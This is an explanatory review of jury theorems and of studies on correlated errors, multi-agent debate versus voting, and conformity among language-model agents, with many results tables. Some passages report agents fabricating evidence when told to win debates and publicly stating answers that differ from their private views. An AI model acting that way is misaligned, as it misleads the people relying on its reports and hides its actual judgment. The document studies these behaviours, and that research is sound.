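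The repair makes the other assumption harder to defend. On a problem with misleading evidence, most voters will probably be wrong, so p can't be above one half on every problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann with a weaker assumption. There must be at least as many problems on which voters are 70% accurate as problems on which they are 30% accurate, at least as many at 60% as at 40%, and so on. Large crowds are then "fallible but better than small groups", in the words of *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*. Leaving aside problems on which the evidence favours neither answer, a group's accuracy approaches, as the group grows, the share of problems on which the evidence favours the right answer.

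Suppose that the evidence is sound on three-quarters of problems, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. Each voter is again right 60% of the time on average. The probability of a correct majority is then:

| Number of voters | Fully independent | Sometimes misleading evidence | Copying a leader half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
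| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 61% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% | 60% |

Shared evidence reduces the accuracy of a group of five very little, but it reduces the accuracy of a group of 25 by more than ten percentage points. With the opinion leader, 25 voters do slightly worse than five, because the leader's errors cause nearly all of the larger group's wrong decisions.

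Votes can remain independent in this conditional sense after discussion, provided we count what people heard among the common causes. The standard debate procedure guarantees this, because in the last round the agents write their answers separately after reading the earlier messages. Given the question and those messages, knowing one agent's final answer doesn't help predict another's. But the messages may have left every agent with a 95% chance of choosing the same wrong answer, and then a vote among five agents will almost certainly choose that answer. Debate therefore helps only if it makes the agents likely to be right on more questions.

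### When sharing evidence helps a majority

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examine when discussion does this. In their model, a piece of evidence can be a fact, an argument or an intuition, and it has a positive value if it supports one option and a negative value if it supports the other. The evidence is noisy, but on average it points towards the truth. Voters add up the values of their evidence and vote for the option the total supports. During discussion, people share each piece they hold with some probability, and those who lack a shared piece absorb it with some probability.

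The following example has their structure, with invented values:

| Voter | Evidence held | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (−1) | −1 | no |
| 2 | A (−1) and B (+0.5) | −0.5 | no |
| 3 | C (+2) | +2 | yes |

The three pieces of evidence add up to +1.5, which favours "yes", but the majority votes "no". One reason is that A influences two votes while C influences only one, so the vote overcounts evidence that more voters hold. The third voter also has by far the strongest evidence, but each vote counts equally. If the three voters share all their evidence, they all vote "yes".

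Voting can also waste evidence that is informative only when combined. Suppose a committee wants to appoint a political moderate. One member has seen a sign that the candidate is on the far left, and another a sign that she is on the far right. Each would reject her, but if both signs are unreliable, together they suggest she is near the centre. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt this case from other researchers and prove that discussion makes such waste rarer, as long as nobody forgets what they already knew.

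Discussion cannot make the group more accurate than its evidence allows. With five pieces of evidence and the noise level used in most of the simulations, a voter who held all five would be right 86.8% of the time. A large group can approach that accuracy without discussion if each voter has more than an 87% chance of holding each piece, because more than half the voters will then hold all five. With discussion, an initial chance of 20% is enough if each voter has an 85% chance of absorbing a piece once someone shares it.

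Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated groups of nine and found four situations in which discussion can make the majority worse:

- Each voter starts with different evidence, so nothing is overcounted before the discussion.
- People rarely share evidence but readily absorb what others share.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

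Condorcet's theorem describes the first situation. With nine voters who each hold one separate piece of information, each voter is right about 69% of the time and the majority about 89%. Someone who knew all nine pieces would be right 93% of the time, so perfect sharing could add only four percentage points. Partial sharing can lower the majority's accuracy by more than that by giving a few pieces too much influence. In the second situation, the only piece anyone mentions may be misleading, and it then spreads to everybody.

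In all four situations, the harm comes from overcounting the evidence that spreads most. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend discussions in which everyone shares a good deal and no piece of evidence has an advantage. Simulations support this conjecture, but they don't claim to have proved it. Discussion can mislead the simulated voters even though they weigh evidence sensibly and never give in to social pressure.

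Copies of a language model that receive the same question and documents start with the same facts. In the model of discussion, people who all hold the same evidence gain nothing from talking, so these copies could benefit only from arguments that some found and others missed. Agents in a debate also share their answers as well as their reasons, which the model of discussion leaves out. If three matching answers all rest on one argument, an agent that treats them as three pieces of evidence counts that argument three times.

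### Measured correlations between models

Language models' errors are highly correlated even when the models exchange no messages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. Replacing the members of a panel with better models may therefore raise their individual accuracy (p) but also make their errors more similar.

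*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the most common one would have received about 23% of the votes. Its actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. No way of counting the 37 votes could have produced the correct answer to any of these questions, because no model had chosen it.

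Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same retrieved documents and asked them how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong too 77% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 82.4%. A round of debate lowered the accuracy. Because all three models read the same documents, the correlations may reflect misleading evidence as well as common training.

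Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Li and Hai estimated latent correlations, which assume that each vote depends on whether an underlying score is above or below a cut-off. A latent correlation is usually higher than the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, so their figures are not directly comparable with Kota's.

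The latent correlation between open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.58 on items the models should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. Repeated samples are independent given the question, since the program draws each one separately, but they add little because a model that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again.

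Choosing models from different families may not help much either. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family had more closely correlated votes on the items they should have rejected.

For agents that are all equally accurate and equally correlated, Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains however many agents vote:

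Remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here ρ is the latent correlation and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a correlation of 0.59, agents that are each wrong 20% of the time form a majority that is wrong about 14% of the time. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right at most about 63% of the time, however many agents vote. A majority of five independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right 68% of the time.

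These accuracies are calculated from a measured correlation, not observed, and real panels contain unequal agents. Even so, they imply that a debate among such agents that ended in unanimity would beat a vote of any size if the shared answer were right more than 63% of the time, rather than 68%. Similar agents therefore lose less independence by talking, though they may also have less information to share.

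### Choosing how many votes to require

Correlation also affects how many approvals a panel should require. Suppose five agents review computer programs. On good programs they vote independently, and each approves with probability 0.7. On bad programs they all vote the same way, and approve with probability 0.3. All five then approve 17% of good programs and 30% of bad ones, so if good and bad programs are equally common, a unanimously approved program is more likely to be bad than good. A program approved by four votes to one must be good, because the agents never disagree about bad programs. The example is extreme, but Li and Hai show that unanimity can lose value in this way when errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones.

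They used half of their test items to choose how many approvals each panel should require, and the other half to measure the losses from wrong approvals and rejections. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. A threshold that took account of these losses but assumed independent errors reduced the average to 52.50, and allowing for correlation between errors reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising that one kind of mistake can be worse than the other, but allowing for correlation still changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

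### What a split vote reveals

Someone who consults several AI systems usually sees their votes but doesn't know which answer is correct. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers would visibly disagree, which they define as at least two votes on each side. Five advisers who are each right 60% of the time would visibly disagree on 58% of questions. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time would do so on about 61%, even though their majority is almost certain to be correct.

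Visible disagreement is normal in a healthy panel. If a panel's members disagree much less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would on equally difficult questions, their votes are probably correlated. Sasahara and colleagues tested this idea only on simulated panels, whose correlations they set themselves. Their results show how correlation can affect a panel, but not how correlated real AI advisers are.

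Unanimity is stronger evidence when the votes are independent. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time will all give the correct answer in 7.8% of cases and all give the wrong one in 1.0%, so when they are unanimous they are right 88% of the time. If the same five always agree after a discussion, their unanimity adds no evidence, and they are right only as often as the discussion leads them to the correct answer.

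## What debate rounds do to accuracy

In Du and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, debate did better than a vote on the agents' first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting usually accounts for most of debating groups' advantage over a single agent. They support this with experiments and with a model in which any number of debate rounds leaves the agents' accuracy unchanged on average.

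### A model in which debate is neutral

Each agent in the model has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. For example, an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.6, which is its belief in that answer. After each round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

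Suppose the agent reads five answers, one of them its own, and each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three are right and two are wrong. The weights then become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6. In any particular debate the number of right answers may be higher or lower:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
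| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. It changes at random, but its expected next value always equals its present value, as with a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it always equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition.

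The theorem describes the average over many debates, so a single debate can still go badly wrong. If all the agents read the same five wrong answers, each agent's belief in the correct answer drops to 0.3, and they are likely to repeat the mistake in the next round.

Debate can also make a vote less accurate without contradicting the theorem. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five agents share a new belief between 0.3 and 0.8, and a vote is right only 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their errors coincide more often.

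Agents of unequal ability don't meet the theorem's condition. Suppose one agent has a belief of 0.9 in the right answer, the other four have 0.5, and each has a total weight of 5. They produce 2.9 right answers on average. In this model, one round of debate sharply lowers the strong agent's expected belief, to 0.74, and slightly raises the others', to 0.54, while the average stays at 0.58.

### Debate against voting in the original experiments

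Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common-sense questions. The agents debated for two, three or five rounds. In some debates every agent read all the rest, in some each agent read only part of the group, and in some a central agent combined the answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
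| One agent | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Best form of debate | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Vote without debate | 0.769 | 0.724 |

Qwen's advantage from voting comes entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics problems. On arithmetic, voting scored 0.99 and debate only 0.76. On the other five benchmarks, debate was slightly ahead, by 0.70 to 0.69. Llama's results favour voting more clearly, since voting beat the best form of debate on six of the seven benchmarks. Both models were small even by 2025 standards. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did about equally well with either method on the two benchmarks Choi and colleagues tried.

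They also report that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as a martingale would. Qwen's arithmetic results don't fit this pattern well. After three rounds, the group's vote was right on only 67% of the problems. Even if all five agents were right on those problems and two of the five were right on every other problem, their average accuracy would be at most 80%. A single agent working alone scored 81%, so debate probably lowered accuracy there.

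### Whether right answers persuade better than wrong ones

The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. A right answer with a clear proof therefore adds 1 to a weight, the same as a wrong guess. The assumption is doubtful for problems where agents can check the steps.

Another theorem, from *Multi-agent debate for LLM judges with adaptive stability detection* (2025), makes the opposite assumption. It assumes that agents treat each message as evidence about what the problem requires, and that at least one initial message fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. Under some further conditions, debate then beats a vote on the first answers. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Which one applies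 depends on whether correct messages influence agents more than incorrect ones.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) provides some evidence that agents leave wrong majorities more often than right ones, at least among stronger models. Its agents solved puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Three agents proposed a role for every player, then discussed the players one at a time and revised their answers. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Among those that started in a wrong majority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 30%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one team. The stronger models might have corrected themselves without debate, simply by rechecking their own answers.

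The groups also improved greatly:

| Puzzles solved completely | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Vote after debate | 69% | 47% | 36% |
| Average agent before debate | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Average agent after debate | 77% | 56% | 45% |

The initial vote is a weak baseline because it did worse than the average agent. Two weak agents could outvote a strong one, and because the vote settled each player's role separately, it could combine parts of different solutions into one that no agent had proposed, much as in the discursive dilemma. The average agent's accuracy also roughly doubled, which is more impressive. But each agent wrote far more during the debate than before it, and Wu and colleagues do not report how well the agents could have done alone with the same amount of work.

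A rise in the agents' accuracy can also be misleading, because debate helps only if its result is more accurate than a majority vote taken beforehand. In a much larger set of debates, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Agents who just adopt the majority's answer would produce a similar pattern, so these figures don't by themselves show that the agents were persuaded by reasoning. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and all switch to the majority's answer, about 19% of their answers change from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. Each agent's accuracy rises to 68%, but the group's vote doesn't change.

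### Comparisons at equal cost

An agent that takes part in three rounds writes three answers, so a fair comparison gives the vote just as many. Ferreira and colleagues compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine independent answers. They used 23 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters:

| Accuracy (%) | One agent | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
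|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Only the difference on common-sense questions was statistically significant. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also reports that debate always lowered accuracy on such questions. In Ferreira's experiment, debate and voting produced about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents read one another's answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

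A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. Five of the models wrote such long answers that the transcript filled the available context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. After Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with more room, debate's gap behind voting in one comparison shrank from 1.8 points to 0.06. Earlier studies of debate may contain the same fault.

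Mixing models didn't give debate an advantage either. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4% and a vote on nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Personas lowered debate's average from 84.4% to 81.9%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether agents need one another's messages. In each group, ten copies of a small model answered, revised twice and then voted. In some groups the agents read one another's solutions, in others they read solutions to unrelated problems, and in the rest they saw only their own previous answers.

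| Accuracy (%) | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Own answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic problems: Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Hard arithmetic problems: Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Hard arithmetic problems: Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard academic questions: Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard academic questions: Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
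| Hard academic questions: Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Agents that saw only their own answers did better than debaters in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. On arithmetic, Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading the others' solutions. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

Bertalanič and Fortuna may have put debate at a disadvantage by cutting each solution to 140 tokens before passing it on, which could easily remove the step that showed why an answer was right. Even so, an agent that can ignore a truncated solution should not do worse for having seen it.

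*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a single answer, a vote on three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens. Debate was the best method in only one of four cases. On questions that required combining several facts, Llama scored 40.3% with voting and 43.7% with debate. On school mathematics problems, it scored 83.3% with voting and 60.7% with debate, perhaps because the limit left each debater at most 192 tokens per turn.

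### Changing the rules in favour of right answers

If ordinary debate is neutral because right and wrong answers have the same influence, designers could try to give right answers more. Choi and colleagues first did this by preventing agents from changing their answers once they were right. Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 0.836, compared with 0.769 for voting, but this method requires knowing the right answers in advance.

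They then used the majority's answer in place of the correct answer. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. In another, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was 0.763, slightly below the vote. This is not surprising, since both rules push the agents towards the answer that a vote gives without debate.

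Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, did nearly the reverse. After each round, a filtering agent selected the messages that disagreed most with one another and with the majority. The debating agents received only those messages, along with the majority's answer and an estimate of how uncertain each message's author was. With four small models, average accuracy was 1 to 6 points higher than with a simple vote. The filter stops agents from counting a repeated argument as fresh evidence each time they read it, though disagreement alone doesn't favour the truth.

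*Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives debaters a memory of earlier experience and estimates of confidence. On average, its three agents beat a vote on nine answers with all three models tested, so debate can beat voting with the same number of calls. The memory may explain the gain, however, since an ordinary vote has none. The method also did poorly on shared misconceptions. On economics questions where most agents started out wrong, it and two other forms of debate all scored below 10%.

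Another approach is to debate only when it is likely to help. In Yoa and colleagues' system, a leader answers alone and consults another agent only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results on 500 mathematics problems were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote on seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
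| Ordinary debate | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Leader who consults when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The system beats the vote by only four problems, but it uses far fewer tokens. It does not meet the theorem's condition because only the leader receives information, and only on questions where its first answer is likely to be wrong.

Disagreement between independent answers can serve as a similar signal. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, when all three votes differed, debate raised accuracy from 16% to 35% for Llama and from 19% to 25% for Ministral. When at least two votes agreed, debate slightly lowered accuracy for both models. Debating only after a three-way split beat the best fixed method by 1.3 and 1.7 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

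Such a rule misses many of the questions that debate could correct. Hu and colleagues state that 66% of these questions had a unanimous wrong vote, but their breakdown for Llama doesn't support this. Debate corrected the vote on 47 questions. Of these, 17 had a unanimous wrong vote and another 14 had at least two matching votes, which together make up the 66%. The practical difficulty is the same, because a group that mostly agrees on a wrong answer gives no sign that it needs a debate.

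### Tasks and teams that benefit

The strongest case for debate at equal compute comes from finding errors in other models' work. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two models discuss whether a text contained a mistake before a judge model decided. The researchers blame earlier failures on the debaters' instructions. Debaters told to win made up evidence and overstated their claims, while those told to reach agreement dropped objections the judge needed. The researchers instead told debaters to supply missing evidence, look for weaknesses in their own claims and accept good points from the other side. A program checked that their quotations were exact.

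Over ten runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, this collaborative debate scored 83.5 on a measure that rewards finding as many errors as possible. The better model alone scored 81.0, debaters seeking consensus 82.1, and debaters trying to win 62.1. When both models voted instead, the score levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as the alternatives, but the proof assumes that debaters aim to inform the judge, which prompting can't guarantee. The gain was also limited to models of similar ability. When GPT-4o mini debated with the weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o mini alone. On school mathematics problems, collaborative debate did no better than one agent. In a harder competition, it solved 20% of the problems, compared with 13% for the better model alone, but that is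 a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Discussion can also improve on a vote when a team's members differ greatly in ability, though it seldom matches the best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four from models as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The teams talked for four rounds and then voted:

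| Accuracy (%) | Vote without debate | Team after discussion | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic questions) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

The teams beat the vote on every benchmark, by 2 to 14 points, but scored 0.5 to 10.5 points below their best member. Pappu and colleagues report much larger shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% because they compare each team with an ideal that is right whenever any member is right, which no real member achieves. The teams also used more computation than the vote, since they worked over four rounds.

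Choi's model predicts roughly this pattern for unequal agents, whose beliefs move towards the group's average. A simple vote does badly in such a team because several weak members can outvote a strong one. In discussion, the strong member can persuade some of the others, but going by these results, a user who knew which model was best would usually get better answers by asking only that model.

The studies that gave debate and voting equal compute used small or mid-sized models, so they don't show how the two compare among the strongest models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because stronger ones answer nearly all the questions in common benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. Wu's results suggest that stronger models are better at recognising a sound argument against the majority. If so, debate could help them more than it helped Qwen and Llama, but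 only on problems that they still get wrong and whose solutions they can check.

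## Conformity and premature consensus among model agents

Suppose four agents in a debate answer B and a fifth answers A. In the next round the fifth writes that it has reconsidered and now answers B too. The transcript could look the same under any of four explanations:

- Another agent's reasons persuaded it.
- It yielded to numbers, and would have switched after seeing only the others' answers.
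- It would have switched anyway if someone had simply asked it the question again.
- It is withholding dissent, and would still answer A in private.

Debate is supposed to change votes through persuasion. If a dissenting agent switches because it is outnumbered, or votes with the majority without stating its disagreement, its vote only repeats the majority's. If it would have switched without hearing the others, asking it a second time would have produced the same answer with less computation.

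### Separating persuasion from other changes

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the first three explanations by asking each agent to answer again in three different ways. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 academic questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate calls. It saw nothing new in the first call, the others' answers in the second, and their answers and reasoning in the third. The 5,200 cases divide as follows:

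| What the agent did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when simply asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Otherwise stable, but followed the others' bare answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Followed another agent only after reading reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 | | | |

In more than a third of the cases, the agent changed its answer without any influence from other agents. In 29.3% of the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent then adopted the others' answer after seeing it without reasons. Just 487 answers changed only after the agent read reasons, and slightly more of those went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This last comparison is biased against reasons because it excludes any agent that recognised a right answer as soon as it saw one.

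The 960 cases are probably not all pure conformity, because some agents may have checked a bare answer before following it. After adjusting for how many agents were on each side, Hao and colleagues found that bare answers moved 33% of wrong agents to an available right answer, but only 24% of right agents to a wrong one.

The number of correct peers still mattered a great deal. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave 250 agents that had started out wrong the answers of four peers, and varied how many of those answers were right. The agents ended up right 6% of the time with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

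It is also hard to tell yielding from instability. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts differed 22% of the time, so some of the 960 agents might have switched if asked alone a second time. The wording of the request matters too, since GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

Agents can also be persuaded without a good argument. Hao and colleagues showed agents one peer's wrong answer, in cases chosen because agents had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the peer only asserted it and 78% when the peer added text that looked like reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem. The same filler lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's adoption rate from 24% to 12%. A plausible but false argument about the question persuaded all three models tested more often than filler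 did.

When agents shared their answers and reasoning, the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions, the same as when each agent was asked again on its own. Compared with asking again, sharing corrected 107 majority votes and spoiled 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

These proportions do not carry over to other models. When simply asked again, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on disputed academic questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Counting every change during a debate as conformity would badly misjudge Qwen3-Plus, which changed fewer answers after seeing its peers' answers than when it was asked again alone.

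### Yielding without anyone to yield to

Jang's sealed monologues showed that agents may change sides without hearing from anyone. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that even yielding to a stated answer has little to do with who states it. They took questions that six small models had answered correctly, and inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer before asking again:

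| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, from named peers in conversation | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The models seem to treat the inserted text as evidence. In a test on two of the models, one unattributed line moved them more often than one named speaker, and six identical unattributed lines moved them more often than six different speakers. "Yielding to numbers" is therefore a loose description, because the models were not responding only to the number of speakers. Hu and Qu tested models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may be less suggestible, although within the Qwen family the larger ones were more suggestible.

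### Public agreement with private dissent

Researchers can detect withheld dissent only by comparing agents' public and private answers. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had 20 agents discuss norms such as a return to the office. Sixteen were prompted to oppose the norm privately, and each first stated its view where no other agent could read it. Across eight models, 64 to 94% of these opponents then did not oppose the norm in public. When another speaker voiced doubts, opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of the scenarios for seven of the models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

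The experiment's design encouraged this result, because YS assigned the private views and told the opponents that they wanted to fit in. When the opponents had neither that goal nor a prompt suggesting that most others supported the norm, the rate was still 52 to 92%, but this counts neutral statements as conforming. The experiment shows that models can keep giving public answers that differ from their private ones when their roles call for it, but not how often this happens in an ordinary debate about a factual question.

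### A threshold for recovering from a wrong majority

A correct minority can't win over the group if its members keep quiet. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model how much silence a group can tolerate. Each agent chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and each round works as follows:

1. The agent compares its private answer with the majority of the public answers it can see.
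2. If they differ, it states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalisation rate.
3. Otherwise, it states its own answer. It may then reconsider, with a probability equal to ρ times the share of visible answers that disagree with it. When it reconsiders, it reaches the right answer with probability r.

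The net correction rate, g = ρ(2r − 1), measures how much more often reconsideration leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. If ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, g is 0.6.

Now suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. Each right agent faces a wrong majority. It withholds its answer with probability c and then loses it with probability a, so the expected loss is ca. With probability 1 − c it speaks up, which gives the wrong agents a reason to reconsider but also exposes it to doubt. The expected net gain from speaking is (1 − c)g. The minority grows if (1 − c)g is greater than ca, which means that c must be below

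c* = g/(g + a)

With a = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If we ignore the one-round delay before others react, the minority changes in size as follows:

| Withholding rate | Gain from speaking | Loss from withholding | Size after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.16 times as large |
| 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.27 | About the same |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 times as large |

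If agents never internalise what they say, a is 0 and the threshold is 1, so the group can still recover as long as some agents speak up. If reconsideration is no better than a coin toss, g is 0 and the group can't recover even if everyone is candid. Above the threshold, a large enough minority may still win, but a small one disappears. When g is positive, a group that is already unanimously right stays right at any withholding rate, so in this model conformity does harm by protecting wrong majorities.

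Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models. Teams of five chose between two job candidates in hidden profiles, tasks in which the shared facts favour the wrong candidate. In each of three rounds, every agent gave a private answer in a separate call. Telling agents to be honest even when everyone else disagreed reduced withholding, while telling them to value cohesion increased it. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. This relationship also appeared on two of three other benchmarks, but was unclear on the third.

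Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but their teams were still above the threshold under all three instructions because the models internalised the majority's answer more. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and reduced it to a minimum in a sixth, internalisation fell or stayed the same, and net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six. For example, if reasoning raised a from 0.5 to 0.9 and cut g from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.55 to 0.25, and a team that withheld dissent 40% of the time would no longer recover.

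This seems to conflict with Wu's experiment, in which stronger models were better at leaving a wrong majority. The tasks may explain the difference, since Wu's agents could check a puzzle's solution, whereas in a hidden profile an agent that reasons carefully from the shared facts will reach the wrong answer.

The label "withholding" is also misleading for some models. Mansuri and colleagues apply it to any round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately preferring the other answer in the previous round. This includes agents whose private answer has also changed, perhaps because new evidence persuaded them. In a further experiment with four models, the researchers replaced every public answer with the agent's private one. This made discussion more helpful only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so hidden dissent was evidently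 not their teams' problem. When the researchers instead replaced public answers with the visible majority's, almost all the gain from discussion disappeared.

The model also predicts too few recoveries from wrong majorities. Real teams sometimes recover because an agent shares a decisive fact, which the equations leave out. The logs also do not establish that seeing dissent causes agents to correct themselves, since Mansuri and colleagues did not control which agents faced dissent.

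### What remains inside an agent that yields

A private answer is still only a reply to a prompt. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked instead at the model's internal activity. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model must connect the church with Spain. The agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the agent answered again.

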